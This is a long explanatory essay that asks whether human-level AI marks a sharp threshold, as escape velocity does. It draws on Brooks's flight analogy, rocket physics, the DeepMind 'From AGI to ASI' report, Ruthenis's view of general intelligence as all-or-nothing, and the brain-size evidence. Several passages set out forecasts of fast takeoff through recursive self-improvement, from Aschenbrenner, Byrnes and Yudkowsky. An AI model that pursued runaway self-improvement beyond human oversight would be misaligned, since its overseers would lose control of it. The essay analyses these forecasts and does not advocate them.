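# Human-Level AI and the Escape-Velocity Analogy: Is There a Threshold, and Does Crossing It Require a New Architecture?

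## What does it mean to compare human-level AI with escape velocity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the mental work a person can do. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build one, but people who study AI disagree about how progress toward it will go. Some expect machines to improve steadily, a little every few months, and pass the human level without anything special happening at that point. Others think a machine will remain a useful tool that depends on its makers until it crosses a certain level, and will then keep improving, perhaps very quickly, and far surpass people.

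Escape velocity, the speed at which an object thrown upwards never comes back down, is a natural analogy for the second view. Human-level AI corresponds to the critical speed, and people who use the analogy often add that today's kind of AI may be too weak an engine to reach it. The origin of the phrase as applied to AGI is unclear. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) developed a similar analogy in some detail in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, but he wrote of a "gravity well" rather than escape velocity.

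Comparing human-level AI with escape velocity implies three claims: that a sharp threshold exists, that it lies at human level, and that crossing it requires a different kind of system from today's. Someone can accept one of these claims and doubt the others, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the rest. In physics, escape velocity is also a stranger kind of threshold than the analogy suggests.

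### The physics of not coming back

Gravity pulls on anything that moves away from a planet, but the pull weakens with distance, so getting away completely costs a finite amount of energy. An object has just enough if its energy of motion at launch equals that cost, which happens at the speed

v = √(2GM/R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For Earth this comes to about 11.2 km/s. The object's own mass drops out, so a pebble and a cannonball have the same escape speed.

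Now put a cannon on an Earth without air and fire the ball straight up at a fraction x of escape speed. The ball starts with x² of the energy that a full escape costs. It climbs until it has spent all of that, and stops at a height of

h = R · x²/(1 − x²)

At half of escape speed, the ball rises a third of an Earth radius, or about 2,100 km. At 90% of escape speed it rises 4.3 Earth radii. Increasing that speed by a tenth, to 99% of escape speed, multiplies the height by more than eleven, to 49 Earth radii, which is most of the way to the Moon. At escape speed, the formula gives no finite height.

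A ball's launch speed can increase smoothly past escape velocity, and for the first few minutes a ball fired at 0.99 times escape velocity moves much like one fired at 1.01 times. Only the final outcome differs in kind, and that difference takes a long time to show. So there can be a real threshold even when every measurement changes smoothly. A smooth record of AI test scores does not rule out a threshold of this sort, but someone who believes in one cannot point to it on a graph of those scores and has to argue from some account of what happens after it is crossed.

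The formula also applies only if no engine runs after launch. A craft under continuous thrust can leave Earth at walking pace if its engine lasts long enough, though this is wasteful because the engine burns propellant just to hold the craft up. Whether such a craft has reached escape velocity matters only when the engine cuts out.

AI development so far looks much more like the powered craft. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5 times a year, and the efficiency of AI algorithms about 3 times a year. Multiplied together, these give a roughly tenfold annual rise in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. With inputs growing this fast, AI can improve every year without having reached a speed at which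 it would keep improving unaided. The metaphor has a clearer meaning if AI systems come to carry out the research that produces better AI systems. One can then ask whether progress would continue with no further growth in human effort, although it would still need a supply of chips and electricity.

Falling back is harder to translate to AI. A cannonball that is too slow loses all the height it gained, whereas developers can store a trained AI system, copy it exactly and restart it years later. The AI equivalent of a failed launch is therefore a plateau. The nearest thing to gravity is the rising difficulty of research. Genewein and colleagues describe two competing exponential processes: the speed-up that AI brings to research and the growing effort that each new advance requires. They add that it is hard to measure early on which grows faster, roughly as it is hard to tell 0.99 from 1.01.

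### Brooks's aircraft and the Moon

Brooks published his essay in December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. He reports that he is usually the outlier in surveys of experts, with timelines for human-level AI ten or twenty times longer than those of the next most pessimistic person. He also acknowledges that he held his beliefs before he thought of the analogy, so it illustrates his view but is not independent evidence for it.

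In Brooks's analogy, AI research from 1956 onwards corresponds to the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that first got people off the ground. Powered flight began around 2010, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, supplied the first engine with enough power for its weight. Aircraft went on to change war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects AI of the present kind to change the world as much. He also expects deep learning to look quaint one day, just as no modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903 or 1920. But human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and a hundred years of better aircraft will not reach it, because that takes rockets, which rest on different principles. Nobody yet knows how deep the gravity well is, so nobody can say whether the first rockets will be powerful enough.

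The analogy involves two different obstacles. A wing needs air, so an aircraft cannot fly to the Moon however powerful its engine or weak the planet's gravity. A rocket that is too small for its planet falls short only by degree, so more fuel or another stage will help. Talk of engines that are "too weak" suggests the rocket's problem, but Brooks's certainty about present-day AI depends on the wing's. To justify that certainty, he would need to identify something that deep learning cannot do in principle, just as a wing cannot produce lift in a vacuum. He asserts in his essay that such a limit exists but doesn't say what it is. Other critics have proposed candidates, such as the inability of today's models to retain what they learn from experience after training ends.

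The rocket's problem has exact mathematics. A rocket must carry the fuel it will burn later, and so it spends fuel to lift fuel. The result is the rocket equation:

Δv = v_ex · ln(m₀/m_f)

The left side is the total change in speed, v_ex is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the launch mass with fuel, and m_f is the mass without fuel. The mass ratio m₀/m_f therefore grows exponentially with the required change in speed. Shortt (2017), in an article for the Planetary Society, puts the exhaust speed of typical chemical rockets at 3 to 4 km/s. The best hydrogen and oxygen engines reach about 4.4 km/s. For planets as dense as Earth, escape speed is proportional to diameter, which gives the following ideal mass ratios at an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s.

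| Diameter of planet (Earth = 1) | Escape speed (km/s) | Mass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | about 13 |
| 1.5 | 16.8 | about 45 |
| 2 | 22.4 | about 160 |
| 4 | 44.8 | about 26,000 |

Real rockets do worse because their tanks and engines add mass. Hippke (2018) notes in *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* that the Saturn V weighed 68 times as much as the payload it sent to the Moon.

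Brooks guesses that today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit from a planet of twice Earth's diameter, and that at four times the diameter chemical rockets might never be enough. Other estimates of the limit differ. *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here*, by Pomeroy, reports a calculation by the astronaut Donald Pettit, who assumed that propellant can make up at most 96 per cent of a rocket's mass. That caps the mass ratio at 25, and Pettit concluded that people could not leave a planet with 1.5 times Earth's diameter. (The table, which assumes equal density, puts the limit for a ratio of 25 lower, at about 1.25 times Earth's diameter.) Hippke allows for multistage rockets and considers what a civilisation could afford. He finds chemical launches still plausible up to about ten Earth masses. Brooks's planet of twice Earth's diameter, with eight Earth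 masses, falls inside that range, though launches would be extremely expensive. On a known planet near Hippke's limit, a mission like Apollo would need a rocket of some 400,000 tonnes, about 130 times the launch weight of the Saturn V.

The rocket equation sets no maximum speed, but the required mass ratio grows exponentially with speed. Every tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same 10 km/s. A speed becomes "impossible" when somebody runs out of money, material or patience before reaching it.

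Something similar might hold for AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each further step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, exponential growth in compute yields only linear growth in ability. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Even in the first case, ability would rise by a steady amount each year while the tenfold growth lasted. The two cases diverge sharply when the growth in spending slows.

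Nobody can yet say how far away human-level AI is in these units. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans admits this more plainly than Brooks does: there is no coherent theory of what general intelligence is or of how much today's language models can improve. But this uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the rest of Brooks's essay. The well might be shallow, and then only the wing argument would support the confident part of his forecast.

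A reader commenting on Brooks's essay points out another weakness in the analogy. The space between Earth and the Moon is mostly empty, but much that is interesting and useful lies between present AI and human-level AI, including working fragments of minds. The reader argues that ignoring these intermediates risks treating the mind as a vital force that a machine captures all at once or not at all. The reader instead suggests a comparison with the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought impossible without a life force but chemists achieved gradually, by making increasingly complex compounds.

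The reader concedes that useful intermediate steps can mislead by encouraging people to build longer ladders. But those steps can also turn out to be parts of the eventual rocket. Spaceflight supports the comment more strongly than the reader claims. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s, well short of escape speed, and most of the practical value of rockets has come from satellites that stay in Earth orbit.

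### AGI, superintelligence, architecture and paradigm

Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from people using the same words for different things. The DeepMind report offers workable definitions of the two main levels of ability. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs about as well as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every domain. As an example of such a group, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. (The early date rules out the experts building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.) Other writers define superintelligence less strictly, requiring only that a system be far more capable than individual humans in all areas.

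AGI has no agreed threshold either. The essay Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as performance at or above the level of top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and adds that no human has that kind of intelligence. Under DeepMind's definitions, such a system would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Different authors therefore place a threshold "at human level" at quite different levels of capability.

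Human ability also differs from escape speed in that it isn't a single number. Today's systems already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, so the first AGI in the median-human sense will already be far above human level in many respects. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Legg-Hutter measure, a theoretical average of performance over all computable tasks, on which intelligence forms a continuum.

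An architecture is the structure of the neural network that computes the output. The best-known example is the transformer, which today's large language models use. A training method is how a network with a given architecture learns, for instance by predicting the next word in a text, or by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and receives rewards. An architecture and a training method together make a paradigm. Scaling means using more computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) within the same paradigm.

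Writers often say "architecture" when they mean the whole paradigm. For example, when Brooks writes that improving the "basic architecture" of current AI will never be enough, he is criticizing deep learning in general, and a new training method for transformers would presumably not satisfy him. The distinction matters for testing the claim, because a laboratory could overcome a limit of today's systems with a new training method without changing the architecture.

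A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend on the same measure. A threshold effect is a large change in results caused by a small, smooth change in an underlying factor. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate threshold effects with a nuclear reactor, where adding slightly more of the same material makes the reaction self-sustaining. The cannonball also shows a threshold effect, with no discontinuity in its speed.

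### Three claims and four combinations

With those terms in hand it is easier to see how loosely the parts of the escape-velocity picture hang together.

The first question is whether a sharp threshold exists. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large discontinuities are rare in the history of technology, then considers whether something about AGI makes one more likely. One possible reason is that humans have been more successful than other hominids despite differing little from them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats threshold effects as the best argument for a coming jump, but argues that the impact will probably be small because such effects are common in other fields, where jumps are still rare. Neither discussion depends on the AI's architecture.

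A threshold for self-sustaining improvement, if there is one, need not lie at human level. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that it is anthropocentric to assume the critical point for self-improvement is near our own ability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a "reproduction number", which is above one when gains in AI amplify themselves. In one scenario, the number creeps above one and drops back below it well before the simulated AI reaches AGI, with no obvious takeoff. In another, it never reaches one, but AI's contribution to its own research still makes both AGI and superintelligence arrive sooner. These results depend on chosen parameters, so they can't locate the real critical point, but they do show that "self-sustaining" and "human-level" are separate properties.

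Whether human-level AI needs a new kind of system is a separate question from whether there is a threshold. In Brooks's own history of flight, engineers replaced the aircraft engine several times with machines that worked on different principles, and the result was still aviation. A new paradigm can take over and continue progress along much the same curve. An old paradigm might also cross a threshold just by being scaled up.

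People disagree about whether there is a threshold and whether AI needs a new architecture or paradigm. Each of the four combinations of yes-or-no answers has serious defenders. Where the threshold lies is a further question only for those who think there is one.

In the full escape-velocity picture, there is a threshold, and crossing it requires a new architecture. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes comes close to this view in *Foom & Doom 1*, where "foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability. He expects superintelligence to come from a very different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI, rather than from scaling large language models, and he expects the change to be abrupt. However, his prediction is about superintelligence, not the median-human AGI of the DeepMind report. Brooks also thinks a new kind of machine is needed, but he does not predict that progress would speed up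 once AI reached human level.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a leap without a new paradigm. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers would expand the research workforce more than 100,000-fold. These systems would only have to speed up an existing trend, in which better algorithms add about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. He thinks they could fit a decade of that progress into less than one year. On his account, the leap comes at roughly human level because that is when machines can take over the research.

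Some of those who worry about data think new paradigms are more likely to come without a sudden leap. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article on the news site Transformer, argues that AI will probably need new paradigms to become sample-efficient, or able to learn more from the same amount of data. The article also reports the view that such obstacles will lengthen the timetables of a year or less given by writers such as Aschenbrenner. In terms of the analogy, the present engine is too weak on this view, but replacing it will be slow and will not lead to a sudden escape.

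The remaining possibility is a smooth rise on the present paradigm. Byrnes rejects this position, but his impression, which he presents as such, is that probably more than 95 per cent of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance hold it. He adds that many of them, if asked directly, readily agree that important changes in algorithms or training might come before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as though none will.

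## Is general intelligence something a system either has or lacks?

One reason to expect a sharp threshold is that general intelligence may be something a system either has or lacks. In that case, some single step in AI development would have to take a system from lacking it to having it, even if that step looked small at the time. If general intelligence comes in degrees, a threshold needs some other cause.

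In 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), set out the all-or-nothing view that a system either is an AGI or isn't, and that any system that isn't is qualitatively less capable than any that is. By "AGI" he means a system with a particular kind of internal mechanism, whereas the DeepMind report defines AGI by performance. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares share his all-or-nothing view, and that it explains most of the difference between his expectations and those of more optimistic researchers.

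### The analogy with Turing completeness

Ruthenis takes his main analogy from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on an endless paper tape. At each step it reads one symbol, then follows a finite table of rules to write a symbol and move one place left or right. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that other machine. A system is Turing-complete if it can also imitate any such machine, given enough time and memory. Almost all programming languages are Turing-complete, so any calculation possible in one of them is possible in the others.

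There is a sharp threshold between machines that can compute anything a computer can and machines that can't. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can check whether the brackets in a text match only if they don't nest more deeply than it can count. With a stack, which is a pile of notes where only the top one can be reached, it can handle brackets nested to any depth, but it still can't check whether the second half of a text repeats the first. With a second stack, it can compute anything that any computer can. More stacks may save time, but they don't let it solve any new problems.

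Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is similar to Turing completeness. Just as a Turing-complete machine can run any program, a generally intelligent system can derive new methods for any domain, including domains it has never encountered. A system just short of that may have a huge number of methods, but it can't add to them by itself. He divides the ability into a capacity to build a mental model of any structure, which is the part he relates to Turing completeness, and a planning procedure that works on any such model.

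Ruthenis's example of the planning procedure is a person who has forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe. Someone explains the rules and gives the person an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily. The person might practise in imagination, but would probably first look over the rules and notice that the centre square is valuable. An animal, by contrast, learns what a new fruit is and whether it is good to eat at the same time, by tasting it. According to Ruthenis, it cannot work out a use for a concept it has only thought about.

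Ruthenis cites human beings as evidence that such an ability exists. People can treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market, and then reason about the strategy or market directly. With pen and paper, they can deal with systems too large for working memory. Ruthenis concludes that human understanding is limited in how much it can handle, but not in what kinds of things it can grasp. He also thinks there is little choice in how to build a general mind, and compares this with probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning almost completely fix the rules. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reasoner can follow the one correct set of rules more or less closely, and actual reasoners fall all along that range.

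### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues for a similar leap in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). People gradually improve a system for some limited purpose, and one improvement happens to give it unlimited reach. Deutsch calls this a jump to universality, and number systems are among his examples. According to a New York University summary, most early systems had symbols only up to the highest number their users could imagine. A Roman who wanted to write a million with the letter M would have needed a thousand of them. Indian numerals, which we use today, give each digit a value that depends on its place, so ten symbols are enough for every whole number.

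Deutsch believes people made a jump of this kind and became "universal explainers", able in principle to create any explanation that any being could create. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have faster computers with more memory, but those computers could compute only what ours can, unless present physics is wrong. He thinks people resist the universality of explanation because they haven't taken in the universality of computation.

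He also gives examples of systems that have not made the jump. Decades ago he watched a presentation of robots that learned to walk, sometimes in ways their makers had not foreseen. This struck him as creative until he realised that the robots would do nothing new afterwards unless a graduate student thought of it. Computer simulations of evolution also improve for a while and then stop, whereas natural evolution keeps producing new species. In the escape-velocity analogy, the robots and the simulations fall short of the threshold.

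Indian numerals, however, are universal only for whole numbers. Fractions and complex numbers needed further inventions, and nobody knows what a number system universal in every respect would be. An explainer also differs from a universal computer because it has to come up with the explanation, rather than run whatever program somebody supplies. And ability to explain varies a good deal between people. Very few could have discovered relativity and many cannot follow it, yet those who can't follow it explain other things well. A defender of Deutsch can reply that they lack time, interest or background knowledge and would get there eventually, which may be true but is hard to check.

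### A low bar that supplies no programs

Critics of Ruthenis accept that Turing completeness is all-or-nothing but object that it is far too easy to achieve. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits in a table with eight entries, yet the system is Turing-complete. If general intelligence resembles this, the threshold of complexity is very low, and machines passed it when engineers built the first general-purpose computers.

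Those computers did not become intelligent, because a machine that can run any program still needs somebody to find the programs. Some Turing-complete languages are so awkward that hardly anyone can write anything useful in them. One critic therefore thinks that most of the difference between weak and strong minds lies in what they have learned: their concepts, rules of thumb and models of the world. These accumulate gradually. (The critic explains the human lead over other animals in the same way, through language and culture.)

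Ruthenis replies that Turing completeness is only a prerequisite. The property he cares about is the planning procedure, which is of little use until a mind has a rich model of the world to apply it to. He says that if the procedure were both simple and useful on a small scale, programmers would have written it by hand in the last century. In his view, general intelligence is the procedure that produces the accumulated content. The critic answers that widely applicable procedures do exist, such as trial and error or the scientific method, but they are so abstract that nearly all of the work lies in applying them to specific cases.

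Ruthenis's reply makes his position more plausible but greatly weakens the analogy. Nobody has proved that his planning procedure is all-or-nothing, as mathematicians have for Turing completeness, although he hopes for a mathematical treatment one day. He says the planner inherits this property from the Turing completeness it depends on. But a planner that accepts every possible model might still plan well with some models and badly with others, and it might improve gradually.

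Another critic agrees that universality is binary and disagrees about what follows. The quantities underneath it, such as the complexity and generality of what a network has learned, may grow steadily, and the system becomes universal when they pass some level. Nothing need jump at that point. This critic thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal, in which case the world crossed the line without noticing. (What a transformer can provably compute is a separate question.)

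A third reader suggests the sum of a geometric series as a better picture than an on-off switch. The sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. If r is the number of further useful ideas that each new idea leads to, a single idea eventually yields 2 in total at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9, and 100 at r = 0.99. At r = 1 the total has no limit. This is an exact threshold, like the cannonball's escape velocity, but the total becomes large well before r reaches it, so two systems below the threshold can differ greatly.

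Ruthenis expects a delay between the mechanism forming and its effects appearing. Modern humans spent many thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built civilisations, and a newly formed general intelligence inside an AI might at first have little influence over the rest of the system. But he fears the delay could be very short, because today's models have far more computing power than he thinks a minimal general intelligence needs. The mechanism might form and take over within a few steps of a single training run.

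### Does every human have it?

Ruthenis argues that practically all humans have general intelligence. On this view, humans fall short of superintelligence because the brain has limited computing power and because the general part of the mind cannot rewrite the other parts, such as the instincts.

An obvious objection to this answer is that humans have had the property for a very long time, yet an individual human does not rapidly improve without limit, so an AI that acquired it might also end up at human level or below. Ruthenis sees no reason why an AI would stop there, since developers can keep training it and giving it more computing power. He also thinks that nobody could tell a weak general intelligence from a very good imitation by its behaviour, so developers would probably continue past the human level without realising what they had. This account is coherent, but most of the leap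 in it now comes from scaling, and having the property is only one of the conditions.

Ruthenis thinks that humans have the property partly because of introspection. He adds that nobody has yet found anything that people cannot model. If every species merely had its own specialised abilities, he would expect some animals, such as octopuses, to carry out successful plans that humans could not understand. But people can usually work out what an animal is doing and why. His critic replies that the world was once as incomprehensible to humans as to other species, and that people came to understand it by pooling observations and tools over many generations.

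### The board game and other tests

Ruthenis tentatively proposes a test in which people teach an AI a board game it has never seen, about as complex as chess. They explain the rules in words, with pictures if the system can use them. A system below the threshold should play worse than an average person learning the game the same way. If a system had abilities like this and its capabilities did not then explode, his view would be wrong, unless its developers had deliberately trained it to be short-sighted.

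He then takes back much of the offer. Nobody knows how different a game must be from all known games before ordinary pattern-matching stops working, so he doubts he would trust the result. Inventing a new scientific field unaided would convince him, but he admits this bar is too high, since most humans couldn't meet it.

A test based on dates has the same trouble. Developers could train a model only on what people knew up to some year and see whether it makes the later discoveries. Over a short interval, the model might succeed by combining ideas from physics and biology that no one person had read together, while over a long one, such as 1940 to 2020, nearly every human would fail too. A critic proposes removing one field from the training data, such as complexity theory, and giving the system the problems that led people to invent it. This seems the most promising suggestion, though removing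 every trace of a field would be laborious. Ruthenis would rather look inside the network for the mechanism, and mostly doesn't expect a behavioural test to change his mind before the matter is obvious anyway.

Part of his case is now weaker. In 2023 he cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence that language models only recombine what they know. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list results that AI systems had produced, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs. Even if all of this is recombination, being limited to recombination matters less in practice the more it can achieve.

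### Intelligence as a score

The best-known formal alternative treats intelligence as a quantity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. After each action the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this description. The agent's score is

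Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

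There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will, on average, do well on this measure.

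On this measure, an agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one complicated environment and is useless elsewhere. A crude learner that records which actions brought rewards outscores Deep Blue. An agent that also remembers its previous action does better, and one that looks two steps ahead does better still. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, which weighs every computable explanation of its experience and plans perfectly.

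The DeepMind report, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses this continuum. Genewein and colleagues infer that AGI and superintelligence need no exact cut-off on the scale, as long as they are far apart. On this measure, agents differ in generality by how much they can achieve and in how many environments.

The examples at the lower end suggest how this can be true even if individual abilities are binary. In one simple environment, the agent earns a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. An agent can learn this rule if it remembers its last action and cannot otherwise. The total of enough small all-or-nothing abilities looks gradual. Ruthenis has to show that one of them makes so much else possible that it dominates the total.

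However, a continuous scale doesn't rule out a threshold, just as a smoothly rising launch speed doesn't rule out escape velocity. The score might rise slowly with computing power for years and then very steeply over a short stretch. Genewein and colleagues say that, given ideal algorithms, the measure is smooth with respect to computing power, but that the abilities of real systems, and progress in AI, may be jagged. So their continuum justifies loose definitions of AGI and superintelligence, but not a forecast of steady progress.

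Even a machine that suddenly became able to do original science might gain very little on this measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost entirely determine an agent's score. The rules of chess alone take far more than 100 bits to write down.

The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, because an environment with a long description in one language may have a short one in another. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015) later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this dependence makes the measure entirely subjective. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. The exact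 score is also impossible to calculate. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

### Are humans general at all?

Both views so far treat human intelligence as at least roughly general. Yampolskiy (2020) disagrees in *Human ≠ AGI*. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and argues that humans do not meet this definition. For example, programs can estimate a person's age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, or recover passwords from the sound of typing. He thinks people without computers could not learn to do these things efficiently.

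He borrows a more principled example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun is sure that if a device scrambled them in a fixed but random order, the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if the device were fitted in infancy, because the cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A neural network that makes no assumption about which inputs are neighbours would learn as well from the scrambled signal as from the original.

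Ruthenis could answer that a person with suitable instruments would measure the scrambling and write a program to undo it. On his account, the visual cortex is specialised, but the general part of the mind can work around it. So the disagreement depends heavily on whether tools count, and Yampolskiy mostly excludes them. LeCun also argues that people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine tasks outside their comprehension, and this point is harder to answer. If he is right, nobody having found anything humans can't model is only weak evidence that humans are general, since people with large blind spots would report the same thing.

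Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who calls general intelligence a spectrum and not a binary property. But Yampolskiy's own conclusion is closer to Ruthenis's than the quotation suggests. He defines AGI as a system that can learn everything learnable, equates it with superintelligence, and concludes that takeoff must be fast "from definitions". This definition puts the threshold far above human level, but it cannot show how long machines will take to get there from human level, or whether they will pass through every level in between.

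His argument does weaken the claim that human level is special. Yampolskiy suggests that the AI programs of 2020, combined, would already outperform any individual person on an average like Legg and Hutter's, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Legg and Hutter also wondered whether humans would score very high, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If their scale has a steep stretch, nothing in the definition places it near human level.

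### What each view predicts

If generality is all-or-nothing, systems below the line should keep failing in truly unfamiliar domains however far developers scale them up. Crossing the line should improve many unrelated abilities at about the same time, and researchers who can interpret a network's internals should find a common mechanism behind the improvements. The system should then be able to build new concepts on its earlier ones while needing much less new data or human correction.

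If generality comes in degrees, there should be many partly general systems. They would learn some new games from the rules and fail at others, and they would learn more games as training improved. One of Ruthenis's critics predicted in 2023 that a good test would show that language models have modest fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge, and that this ability would then grow fairly continuously. On this view, general intelligence may not depend on a single mechanism.

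The smooth progress of AI so far is weaker evidence against Ruthenis's view than one might hope, because he says that a weak general intelligence would look much like none. Future progress could test his view better, since he does not expect an AI that plainly invents its own concepts to stay near the human level for long. If AI systems founded new fields of research for several years while improving no faster than before, that would be very hard to reconcile with his view.

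## Does the gap between humans and other apes show a threshold?

Only humans are known to have founded sciences and built spacecraft, and they descend from apes that did neither. If a small change in the brain was enough for that, a small change in an AI system might have an equally large effect. This is probably the most common argument for a threshold near human level, and critics have disputed nearly every step of it.

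### The argument from brain size

Yudkowsky and Soares give the argument in its simplest form in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The two are wired somewhat differently, but they have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains also became only slightly bigger and better at each step. Yet only humans have traveled to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that gradual growth carried our ancestors across at least one threshold, and they think the same can probably happen with AI.

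They don't claim to know what the threshold was. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that each had to be good enough. So they can't say how close AI is to a similar point. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or getting there might take an entirely different architecture and a decade of research.

A fourfold increase is small by the standards of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, had about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or about five fourfold increases. The models became far more useful over that time, but the change was nothing like the leap from chimpanzees to people. A defender of the threshold can say that it lies at a larger size, but fourfold growth clearly doesn't produce such a leap from every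 starting size.

An earlier version of the argument relies much less on brain size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that the difference in brain size "tells us very little", because most of what separates humans from chimpanzees is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he would expect humans to have evolved much faster if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to produce them from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a brain not much bigger than an ape's.

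Yudkowsky does conclude from the growth in our ancestors' brains that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worth the energy it used. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that did the old work with less energy, but our ancestors' brains grew. He borrows this argument from economics, where a similar effect is known as the Jevons paradox: when lighting becomes more efficient, people may spend more on it in total. He also sees no sign that each advance took far longer than the last. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

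This is decent evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, at least up to the human level. It is weaker evidence for a threshold, because a smooth rise would also produce steady returns at every step. Brain growth also did not continue. Yudkowsky points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and infers that selection for brain size alone has not been strong in recent evolution.

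### Counting neurons

Until the 2000s nobody had directly counted the neurons in a whole human brain. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent then developed a method that starts by turning preserved brain tissue into a kind of soup, as she explains in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Researchers count the cells in small samples of the soup and multiply to estimate the total.

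Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used such counts to work out how brain mass M increases with the number of neurons N in different groups of mammals. The relation is roughly

M ∝ N^1.55 for rodents, and M ∝ N^1.06 for primates.

When the number of neurons grows tenfold, a rodent brain becomes 35 times heavier and a primate brain only 11 times heavier, because neurons get bigger in larger rodent brains but not in larger primate brains. This helps explain why capuchin monkeys are smarter than capybaras. A capuchin's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's weighs 75, but the capuchin has more than twice as many neurons.

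She fitted the primate rule without human data, then applied it to a human-sized brain. It predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kg, and her group had counted 86 billion in people. A rodent brain of that weight would have about 12 billion. She concluded that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". The rule fits less well for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in much of our thinking. It predicts 25 billion neurons there, and people have about 16 billion. She calls this slightly below expectations, though the shortfall is about a third. People have no more neurons than the primate rule predicts, in either the cortex or the whole brain.

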